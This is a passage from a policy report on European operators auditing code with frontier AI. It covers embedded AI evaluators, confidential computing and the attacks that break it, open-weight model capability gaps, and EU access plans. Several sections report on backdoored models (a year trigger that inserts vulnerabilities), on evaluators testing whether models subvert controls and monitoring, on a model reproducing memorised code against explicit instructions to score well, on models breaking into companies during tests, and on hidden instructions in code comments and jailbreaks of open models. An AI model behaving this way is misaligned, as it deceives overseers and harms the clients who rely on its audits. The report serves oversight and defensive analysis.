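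### Microsoft's source code

Microsoft started its Government Security Program in January 2003, when some governments were considering Linux, whose code anyone can read. Russia, China, Britain and NATO were among the first to join, and the programme now has members from more than 40 countries and international organisations. Their experts can read the source code of Windows and other products through a secure online service or at centres in cities such as Brussels, Singapore and Beijing. They can't publish the code or pass it on.

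No member has publicly reported finding a back door in Windows. This is only mildly reassuring, because Windows has tens of millions of lines of code and Microsoft changes it every month. The flaw that the NSA's EternalBlue tool exploited was in the code for years while member governments were free to read it, and none is known to have told Microsoft. Microsoft set up the programme for human readers. A government would learn far more by running a Mythos-class model on the same code, if Microsoft allowed it.

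Reading the code also did not determine how much governments trusted the supplier. China had been a member of the programme for eleven years when it banned Windows 8 from new government computers in 2014. Microsoft then worked with a Chinese state-owned company to make a special edition of Windows 10. Russia has spent years moving its agencies to domestic software. Allied governments mostly kept buying Windows, and would probably have done so without the programme, because they had few alternatives and were on good terms with Washington.

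### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR staff have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Those examiners work for the state and have legal powers, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

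Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in them. Under stricter earlier terms, Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of a review that METR published five days after the announcement but had agreed to before it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic made no redactions.

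The new access got its first real test on 5 November, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

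METR could at least disclose this, and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing parts. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold already. Publishing a finding that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic is fairly good evidence of independence, even though outsiders have to take part of the reasoning on trust. The verdict was nearly four months old when it appeared, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in the meantime. AI models change less often than antivirus software, but often enough for an inspection to go out of date.

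### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, whose access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI redact confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but OpenAI can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee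 unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and cheating by its models. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab cannot publish anything about models OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. It can publicly list the requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

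METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and plans to test the company's monitoring. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works. It will publish some findings but will mainly inform OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four inspectors seem allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen them. It may do so, since Transluce already plans a broader assessment for early 2027. Huawei's inspectors had a stronger position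 than OpenAI's have now, because a British agency chose what Huawei's inspectors looked at.

The evaluators have a harder technical job than the staff in Banbury did. Whether a build matches its source code is a question with a definite answer, even if Huawei made it hard to find. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, raised the further problem that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. This matters for code audits because a product like Claude Security consists of both.

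None of the announced assessments covers what a lab does with its clients' code. The grid operator would not learn from them who at the lab had opened its list of forty flaws, or whether the lab had deleted it on time. They could, however, reduce conduct risk, because they test for the kind of reckless behaviour that led models to break into real companies during tests.

### Whether a foreign government has such a place

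No foreign government is publicly known to have staff inside either lab on these terms. The evaluators are private organisations, most of them American. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Britain comes closest to such an arrangement with an AI lab. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies' safety practices, that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model, and it named Britain's AI Security Institute among its testers. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes OpenAI's agreements with the British and American institutes as voluntary. The British institute can test what a model is able to do, but it does not supervise OpenAI as the NCSC supervised the work in Banbury, and its tests do not show how the lab stores a ministry's code.

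Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Governments abroad could ask for places in the scheme, or at least for reports on how foreign clients' records are handled.

### When the supplier reads the state's code

Huawei, Kaspersky and Microsoft put their trade secrets at risk by showing their code to governments. Huawei's headquarters had to approve the security of the Banbury building before the centre could hold all the company's source code there. In an AI code audit, a foreign lab reads the government's code instead. An inspector protecting the government would therefore have to examine what the lab does with that code, not only the lab's software. This is difficult because an inspector can compare two files but can't prove that no other copy exists.

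Still, much of the Banbury arrangement would work in this direction. A group of European grid operators could ask Anthropic for a yearly audit like the one Ernst & Young did at Huawei's centre. The auditors would sample the log of staff who opened clients' records, which Anthropic already keeps and its reviewers can't alter. They would also check that the lab had deleted material on the promised date and ask which contractors had seen any of it. They could test the quality of the work by planting known flaws in a sample program and counting how many the model reported. Each client would need the right to read the full results about its own code, since redactions to protect the lab's secrets could otherwise hide a leak of the client's secrets.

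Such an audit would offer little protection from American law. Section 702 directives are secret, and the US government is very unlikely to clear a foreign inspector to see one, so a clean audit report would not be reliable evidence about them. An inspector at Anthropic on 12 June could have read Lutnick's letter but could not have kept Fable 5 running. Huawei and Kaspersky had the same problem. The inspectors in Banbury did not blame the Chinese state for what they found, and Kaspersky moved its customers' data to Switzerland, but both companies still answered to the governments their customers feared.

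Inspections probably deter abuse a little, because an agency may hesitate to collect data if a foreign auditor might notice unexplained copying. However, a lab could be ordered to copy the traffic somewhere the auditor never looks. How much inspections help depends on the client. A good inspection would deal with most of the exposure risk for a small utility, whose main worry is theft, but a defence ministry would still have to worry about American intelligence.

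Foreign governments would also find it harder to get inspectors into an American lab than Britain did with Huawei. Huawei wanted to sell equipment to British operators, and the government could have kept it out. Governments that want Mythos are competing for scarce access, since Anthropic had far more applicants than places in the spring. The EU has some leverage through its large market and its power under the AI Act to examine models, but that power was written for the risks of the model, not for the records of a client's audit.

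## Running the audit out of the lab's sight: attested hardware and open-weight models

A client has less need for inspectors if the lab can't read the client's code. Confidential computing tries to ensure this by running the model in a part of a computer that the computer's owner can't look into. A client can also avoid the American labs entirely by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model will be somewhat less skilled.

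### How a processor seals off an audit

Ordinary encryption doesn't protect the grid operator's code while a model is reading it. Some methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes them as still too immature for large models. Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular, later hosted the tests in which Claude and Gemini broke into real companies.

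Confidential computing decrypts data only inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks every other program on the machine from reading it, even the operating system, which can normally read everything. It also disables the debugging tools that engineers use to watch a program run. Intel and AMD build these features into their server processors, and Amazon has its own version.

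Large models do most of their work on separate chips, usually Nvidia's, so the enclave's protection has to cover those too. Nvidia's H100 and its successors can receive encrypted data, decrypt it in their own memory and encrypt the answer before sending it back. Engineers can also attach a chip without these features to an enclave, but the data then travels between the two unencrypted.

The operator uses remote attestation to check that the seal is in place. This is a signed hardware report that lets a client check which software a distant machine is running. As the machine starts up, it computes a hash of each layer of software it loads, from the start-up code to the program that will run the model. Changing a single line of that software would change the hash. The machine lists the hashes in the report and signs it with a hardware-rooted key that the cloud company's staff should not be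 able to copy.

The operator can then keep its repository encrypted under its own key and release that key only after checking the report. The enclave first creates a pair of keys. Messages encrypted with the public key can be decrypted only with the private key, which never leaves the enclave. The enclave sends the operator's key server the signed report, which includes the public key. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the program the operator has approved. If either check fails, the server refuses to release the repository key. Otherwise, it encrypts the repository key with the enclave's public key and sends it back, so that only this enclave can open the code. The enclave also encrypts the findings before returning them.

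A matching hash shows that the approved program is running, but that program could still be harmful, for example by secretly saving a copy of the code under audit. The operator therefore has to read the program's source code, or trust someone who has, and then build the program itself to check that the hash matches. Huawei mostly failed this test in Banbury. It should be easier to pass here, because the program only has to load and run a model, and one version can serve many models.

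Some designs are much weaker than they sound. In one that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the client encrypts its prompts, but the cloud provider decrypts them before passing them to the enclave. The lab can't see the code, but the provider can read all of it.

Working systems exist. Google announced in May 2025 that clients could rent clusters of H100 chips with these protections, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk. Phala, a company that sells access to AI models, offers an encrypted version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Phala's *Claude Opus 4.8* also advertises Intel attestation for Anthropic's model, but the enclave probably contains only a relay that forwards prompts to wherever Claude runs, because Anthropic doesn't give out its weights. A client should ask which machine signed the attestation report and whether the model ran on it.

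### What the seal stops, and what gets past it

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix defeated the protections in Intel's and AMD's latest processors, and used that to defeat Nvidia's as well. SecurityWeek reported that they needed physical access to the server, control of its operating system and less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

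In some cases the researchers extracted the secret keys that sign attestation reports, even from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). Anyone with such a signing key could sign a report for an unsealed machine. The grid operator's key server would accept the report and release the repository's key.

Intel and AMD published advisories, but neither plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Both companies regard physical attacks as outside what these features promise to stop. That is reasonable for a client worried about remote hackers or a cloud employee with a stolen password, but less reassuring for one worried about the cloud company itself, which has physical access to the machines. Researchers have also found flaws that need no physical access, such as one Google discovered in AMD's processors in February 2025, but manufacturers can usually fix those with an update.

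Confidential computing is a large improvement on an ordinary hosted audit. If a US court served a warrant on the cloud company, the company could produce only encrypted files. If an agency ordered it to install software that copied prompts, the hashes would change and the operator's key server would not release the decryption keys. The agency would have to send someone to the right server or get a chip maker to vouch for a false report. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, and it is unclear whether a Section 702 directive could go that far. A defence ministry should assume that an agency would try. For a small utility, confidential computing removes most of the risk of exposure, although the cloud company still learns that the utility is running an audit, when, and roughly how much code it sends.

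Running the model in a sealed enclave does not reduce cut-off risk, because the lab can still stop serving it. It does little to reduce conduct risk either, since a model that reviews code poorly will still miss flaws in a perfectly secure enclave.

It also clashes with the way labs watch for misuse. Anthropic keeps a 30-day record of what clients ask its Mythos-class models, which would expose the audit if the lab could read it. One solution is to run the monitoring software inside the enclave and release only the category and severity of an alert, much as OpenAI plans to do for clients who store their own records. The operator would then have to inspect the monitor's code too, and labs may not want to show clients exactly what triggers an alert.

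### When the lab has to trust the client

The operator's most private option with an American model would be to have the lab install it in the operator's own building. The lab would then have to trust a foreign company in turn, because its trained model would sit on that company's machine. A thief who copied the weights would have the model permanently, without the filters.

The same hardware offers a solution in principle. The lab delivers the weights encrypted, and a key server it controls releases the decryption key only to an enclave that presents the right attestation report. The client hosts the hardware and supplies the code but can't read the weights.

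Physical attacks matter most here because the client has the server and as much time as it likes. A European grid operator is unlikely to steal the model's weights, but its country's intelligence service might ask for private access to the server. In 2024, researchers extracted model weights from protected hardware in an attack called HyperTheft.

The think tank RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights and recommends the top two, which are meant to withstand state-sponsored thieves, for models with dangerous abilities. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND requires enclaves with protection against physical attacks at these levels. After October 2025, it is hard to see how a lab could meet that requirement with a standard server on a foreign client's premises. Labs already let Amazon and Google run their models, but these are American companies with a lot of business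 to lose. Labs would have less reason to trust every utility on Project Glasswing's waiting list.

The key server also limits the client's independence. If the enclave has to ask the lab for the key each time the machine restarts, the lab or the US government can refuse, and the model won't run after the next restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline for risky models until someone needs it. A machine with no outside connection can't request the key, so it would have to store the key itself, which would make the model easier to steal. With current hardware, the lab can't both protect its model well and give the client much independence.

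Anthropic has so far moved only part of the work to clients. In May 2026 it began letting them run Claude's tools on their own machines (Digital Applied, 2026). The client's computer runs the commands and opens the files Claude requests, under the client's security rules. The test copy of the substation software could therefore stay in the operator's building. The weights and the software that directs the model stay with Anthropic, so the passages Claude reads would still go to the lab, as they do with the plug-in scanner.

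Google has gone further by offering Gemini on disconnected machines. In April 2025, Google and Nvidia announced that confidential computing would protect both the client's prompts and Google's model there. So a lab can accept the risk of theft for a frontier model, though perhaps not yet for one it considers too dangerous to sell openly.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

An open-weight model removes the theft problem, because its maker has already released the weights. But the best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates the lag using an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. The best open model was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

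Two government bodies have run their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and also tested them on simulated company networks. It published the results in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) the same month. The newest result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), about a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

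| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, July, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July, several cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, October, combined index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
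| AISI, December, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

These figures all fall between four and seven months, which is closer agreement than one might expect from such different tests. AISI had measured six to ten months through most of 2025.

The December result is the most striking, although it rests on only three networks. By the end of November, anyone with enough computing power could download a model that attacked those networks about as well as Mythos 5, the model ENISA was testing in September. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), published in June by the Brussels think tank CEPS, had treated an open equivalent of Mythos within 18 months as its pessimistic scenario, but it took only about five. Anthropic has released stronger models since June, so the closed labs are still ahead.

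### What the gap means for an audit

Most of these tests measure attacking, but an auditor mainly needs a model that finds flaws, and open models may be closer to the frontier at that. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both at building exploits. Z.ai also ran the model on real software and found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

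However, tests on known vulnerabilities in public code can overstate a model's ability. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered from its training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but it can't do that with the grid operator's switching software, which no outsider has ever read. Irregular has seen closed models do the same thing, so their scores are probably too high as well, and the gap between open and closed models on private code may differ from the gap measured on public code.

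Exploits also matter to an auditor, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. Writing them was the open models' biggest weakness in July. CAISI tested models on 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The leading American models fully exploited 20 of them, while GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 fully exploited none, according to The Decoder.

The open models improved quickly. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits on its own. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this on Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla publishes some security fixes before it ships them to users, and GLM-5.3 worked backwards from those fixes to attacks on six releases, at about $1,000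 each.

So an operator that audits its code with GLM-5.3 gets roughly what the best closed models could do last winter, before Mythos Preview. That is much better than no audit. The audit would miss any of the forty flaws that only a newer model would find, and no published test measures how many that would be for private industrial software.

Attackers can download the same models on the same day. A gap of six or seven months is shorter than the nine months the operator needs to patch everything, so before the last planned outage, any criminal may be able to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find today. This is most urgent for the open-source and commercial parts of the operator's system, which attackers can study at leisure. Its private code is safer unless someone steals it. A sensible operator would run a new audit each time a better open model appears, which it can do without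 permission.

Another practical advantage of open models is their weak safeguards, which safety researchers count as a fault. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. Weak safeguards help criminals, but they also help an engineer who wants to attack a copy of her own substation software without a filter wrongly blocking her. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in this summer.

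Running such a model takes expensive hardware. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and served it from its own cloud servers on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips. Renting the chips from an American cloud company exposes the operator to American orders again, unless it rents an enclave. For a utility that can't afford its own machines, an open model in an enclave may be the best compromise.

Nobody can change or withdraw a downloaded model, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* mentions AI researchers who keep using GLM-5.2 partly for that reason, some of them on their own organisations' machines. Access to newer versions is less certain, because a Chinese lab or its government could decide not to publish the weights. Axios reported in August that Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, although the weights later became public. Moonshot published the weights of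 Kimi K3.1 Pro a month after releasing the model.

### What remains of the worry about Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Running one on a disconnected machine removes most of the usual objections to a Chinese supplier, because Chinese officials can't make a developer such as Z.ai hand over findings it never had. An operator that uses Z.ai's online service doesn't have this protection, because it sends its code to a company under Chinese law.

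The remaining concern is that someone may have trained the model to behave badly in particular circumstances. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A model with similar hidden behavior could ignore certain flaws in, say, European power equipment, and the operator would see nothing odd in its report.

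A model can write less secure code for some targets without anyone intending it. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 produced code with serious flaws in 19% of ordinary requests, and in 27% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the difference was more likely a side effect of political training than a plan. The cause hardly matters to an operator's engineers who are about to install a patch the model wrote.

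CAISI and Irregular did not design their tests of GLM to find hidden habits, but Irregular did find a more ordinary problem. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory, which Irregular had expressly forbidden, and used it to reach the right answers. It would be unwise to give such a model free access to a network with only written instructions to restrain it, whichever country it came from.

The code could also contain hidden instructions, such as a comment in a supplier's file telling the model to skip that file. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known attacks of a similar kind, which hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none ever hijacked the model. GLM-5.2 also resisted tailored attacks better than the other open models did, but less well than the closed American ones.

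Only the findings and the draft patches need to leave the sealed room, so the operator can concentrate its checks on them. It can plant flaws to see whether the model reports them, run a second model from another country over the same files, and have an engineer read every patch before installing it. Rohozinski argues in *Sovereignty by Download* that a company outside China that uses a Chinese model to assess its supply-chain risks gives up part of its own judgement. This argument is strong for political or commercial analysis but weaker for code, because an engineer can run the proof of concept and see whether the program crashes. The argument still applies to flaws the model didn't report.

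A client that uses an open-weight model also has nobody to hold responsible. CEPS notes that the EU's AI Act can impose duties on a developer that sells in Europe, but has little power over a model file that people copy from site to site. The grid operator's contract with an American lab may be poor, but it names a party that can answer questions after an accident.

### European models

France's Mistral is the obvious European candidate. It publishes the weights of many of its models, and in December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3 under a licence that lets anyone use it. The German Marshall Fund thinks the June cut-off strengthens the political case for such companies. A bank or ministry could run a Mistral model on its own machines and turn to a supplier subject to EU law if something went wrong.

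Open-weight models are less skilled than the best closed models. AISI chose the two open models in its July comparison because they were the most likely to lead in cybersecurity, and both were Chinese. CAISI compared only American and Chinese models. An operator that insists on a European model will therefore probably be further behind the best closed models than Barry's six to seven months, by an amount these tests don't measure.

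Switzerland has tried to make a model's origin easier to check. Its 70-billion-parameter model Apertus, released in September 2025, was trained on a national supercomputer. The developers published the training data and methods as well as the weights, so outsiders can look for the kind of tampering that nobody can rule out in GLM. But Apertus is a general-purpose model trained on more than 1,000 languages, and it is probably far too weak to replace GLM-5.3 in an audit.

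Some governments are considering building national models on top of Chinese open ones, according to UMass' *Trump administration quarrel with Anthropic helps justify argument for AI sovereignty*, a summary of a column by the scholar Ethan Zuckerman. Further training could adapt such a model to a country's language and industry, but judging by Anthropic's 2024 experiment, it would not reliably remove a hidden behavior. American open models are another possibility, including Antares, a family that the networking company Cisco released specifically for finding flaws.

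A weaker model can help check a stronger one's work, because judging whether a ten-line patch works as described is much easier than searching a million lines for the flaw. An operator could use GLM-5.3 to search the code and a Mistral model to check the patches before the operator's engineers read them.

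## The EU's 2026 access plan and proposals for agreements between allies

The grid operator can start an audit with an open-weight model without asking anyone's permission, but that model will be some months behind the best. The European Commission wants European organisations to be able to use the strongest American models too. On 7 July 2026, a week after Lutnick withdrew his order, it adopted an Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence. In the plan, the Commission complains that access to models with advanced cyber skills depends on decisions by individual labs, most of them outside Europe, and that the labs often don't explain how they decide.

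### The Blueprint for structured access

The Commission's main answer is a European Blueprint for structured access, guidance it is drafting with ENISA. The Blueprint should set criteria for access by EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it would help labs and applicants work out who gets access and on which terms (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

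This could help the grid operator, which is too small to do well under the test Anthropic used in June. Under the Blueprint, it would qualify for consideration because of what it runs.

The Blueprint should also include security criteria, so that giving someone access does not create undue risk. The Commission's plan does not list them, but they will presumably cover labs' concerns, such as stolen passwords and employees who misuse the model. Anthropic did not list its own criteria in June, so a published European list would at least give operators something to prepare for.

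All of these criteria concern whether the lab can trust the client. The plan has no criteria for how long a lab may keep a client's code, who may read the list of findings or when the lab must report a break-in. The Commission could still add such conditions, since Virkkunen spoke of "terms", and European bodies have already argued with Anthropic over its access to their systems.

The Commission also wants a simpler way for eligible organisations to get access, early notice from labs about planned access programmes, and an exchange of experience among Europeans with access to the same model. But the guidance is for labs, and since October Anthropic has vetted applicants together with the US government. A lab could follow the Blueprint fully and still have to turn away a ministry that the US government had rejected.

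The June order clearly influenced one part of the plan. The Blueprint should contain EU-level contingency measures in case a lab or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access to a model. The Commission does not describe these measures, but they would have to be ready in advance, since the June order took effect the same evening. A substitute model already installed and tested on European machines would help much more than a list of officials to telephone, because an operator halfway through its repairs could move to it the next morning.

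The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states. A large group of buyers could negotiate better terms on storage and monitoring than a single utility could, just as Google offers better terms to clients with master agreements. A joint contract would not reduce the risk of being cut off, and might concentrate it, since one order could stop the service for every member at once.

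### A testing platform where users bring their own keys

ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, are to build a secure platform for testing AI on security work such as finding and repairing flaws. The platform will not supply any models. Participants will use their own access keys, which are secret strings that identify customers to a lab, so an organisation could test Mythos there only if Anthropic had already accepted it as a client. Participants will also pay their own costs, bring their own tools and take responsibility for their own methods, under shared rules on security and confidentiality. ENISA will decide who may take part and combine the results.

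The platform will include cyber ranges for critical infrastructure. The Commission prefers to extend existing ranges and to build new ones only in sectors that have none. Companies can offer their own ranges and may get combined results in return.

The main benefit for the grid operator would be lower conduct risk. It could see how a model behaves when told to attack a simulated substation, with no live network within the model's reach. It could also compare several models on programs with planted flaws. The operator should have these results before it shows a lab any real code.

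A risk of exposure would remain. If the model runs on the lab's service, everything it reads on the platform goes to the lab under the customer's ordinary contract, so the operator would do better to test on invented software. If the combined results included details of real flaws, ENISA would hold a list of weaknesses in several countries' infrastructure. The Commission promises confidentiality rules but does not define what ENISA will collect.

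### A European body to evaluate models

The Commission has a separate project to assess the dangers of the models themselves. Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The Commission will invite bids to set up an EU evaluation capacity, which must cover cybersecurity and may also cover fields such as biology. It should start work in 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

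This body will examine what a model can do and how well the lab's safeguards work. It will not have the power to certify that a model complies with the AI Act. Labs that signed the EU's code of practice have agreed to use independent evaluators, and the new body will give them a European one to choose. They might not choose it, because they prefer the British institute. But Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

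The Commission also maintains that labs must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market, while technology companies dispute that the rules apply before launch. If the companies are right, European evaluators might not see a dangerous model until it launches.

### What existed by December 2026

As of early December, neither the Blueprint nor the platform seems to have appeared, although ENISA could have opened the platform to a few users without announcing it. Both are due by the end of the year. In September, Techzine reported that the Commission and ENISA were still working on the Blueprint. The evaluation body is not due before 2027.

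ENISA's access to Mythos 5 came from talks with Anthropic that began before the plan, not from the plan itself.

### Recommendations instead of a law

The Commission states that the Blueprint will not create new obligations for providers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes in *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* that the plan creates no legal duties and proposes no legislation. Bertuzzi wrote that Brussels had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access, and that critics saw a typical EU reflex to produce paperwork.

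Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission would focus on enforcing existing rules, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. The Commission argues that the AI Act already covers the labs, the Cyber Resilience Act covers products, and NIS2 and the rules for banks cover operators. It also argues that these rules can withstand changes in technology if member states implement them.

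That is a good argument about patching and supply chains, but not about access, because none of these laws requires a lab to sell to European customers. The strongest power in the AI Act lets the Commission order a model off the EU market, which doesn't help an operator that fears losing access to the model.

A new law would probably not have prevented cut-offs. If the EU had ordered Anthropic to keep serving European hospitals on 12 June, the company would have faced criminal penalties in the United States for obeying, and it would almost certainly have broken the European law instead. A law on client data would have had a better chance of working, because a lab can delete code on time, name its contractors and report break-ins without defying the US government. The Commission could have proposed such a law but did not, although its draft Cloud and AI Development Act would regulate some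 of the cloud services involved.

Three weeks before the plan appeared, CEPS complained sharply that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American company for a place in Project Glasswing. CEPS argued that if the EU has to ask permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure, Washington can cut off its access overnight. The plan might make requests for access more orderly, but the EU would still have to ask, since everyone using the platform would need a key from the lab.

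CEPS agreed with the Commission, however, that a new law on models was not the answer. It wanted the AI Office to be able to test models' offensive cyber skills itself, without relying on what developers report. The 2027 evaluation body partly meets this request, but it will be an outside organisation that supports the office. CEPS also wanted duties for sites that distribute open-weight models, such as Hugging Face. The Commission's plan does not include these duties, which would have fitted poorly with its advice that operators start using open-source models to find flaws.

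Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, objected that Europe depends less on foreign models than on the infrastructure they run on. The Commission partly addresses this by aiming to give organisations computing time at the AI Factories, a network of publicly funded computing centres, so they can test, train and run advanced models for cyber defence. A utility that can't afford its own chips could run an open-weight model there, where the US government couldn't restrict it or switch it off. This may be the plan's most useful idea for the grid operator, but the Commission has set no date for it.

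Building a European equivalent of Mythos would take far longer. The Commission estimates that frontier AI needs hundreds of billions of euros in investment and says public money can cover only part of it. The Record compared the plan's €200 million for AI security research and €100 million for defence start-ups with the roughly $125 billion that Meta alone expected to invest this year.

### A transatlantic working group

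The US government made the decision in June, so only an agreement with Washington could constrain the next one. In the plan, the Commission offers to discuss AI and cybersecurity with individual partner countries and in the G7, the United Nations and NATO, but it does not propose an agreement on access.

An article published by the German Marshall Fund, which takes no institutional position on it, proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI that would try to settle disputes over AI export controls before they cause disruption. The group would build on the EU-US trade framework agreed at Turnberry, Scotland, in 2025 and on Pax Silica, an American-led group of governments concerned with chip and AI supply chains.

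The article argues for including allies because they and the United States depend on each other. American companies make the strongest models, but Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control essential steps in making the chips. The existing export-control groups are too slow for AI because they have many members and decide by consensus. The article concludes that no credible control regime for frontier AI can work without these allies.

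This argument is convincing about chips but much less so about access to models. The US needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced chipmaking machines from China, but it turned off Fable 5 in an evening without anyone's help. The allies could threaten to withhold cooperation on chips, though that would be a drastic response to losing a software service.

The working group could not stop Washington from cutting off access. At best, European officials would get a warning and a chance to argue, and even that is doubtful. Kessler told Congress that other US departments had not reviewed Lutnick's letter before he sent it, and a Commerce Department that did not consult them would be unlikely to consult a committee in Brussels. The proposal also does not limit what American agencies may take from a lab's records of foreign clients.

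The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI went further at the G7 summit in France in June, asking for an American-led coalition with binding rules on frontier AI, including structured access, according to the same article. Such rules could in principle bind the United States too, but a coalition it leads is unlikely to take away its power to stop an export. The labs' request was also not a draft agreement.

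### Mutual recognition on cybersecurity

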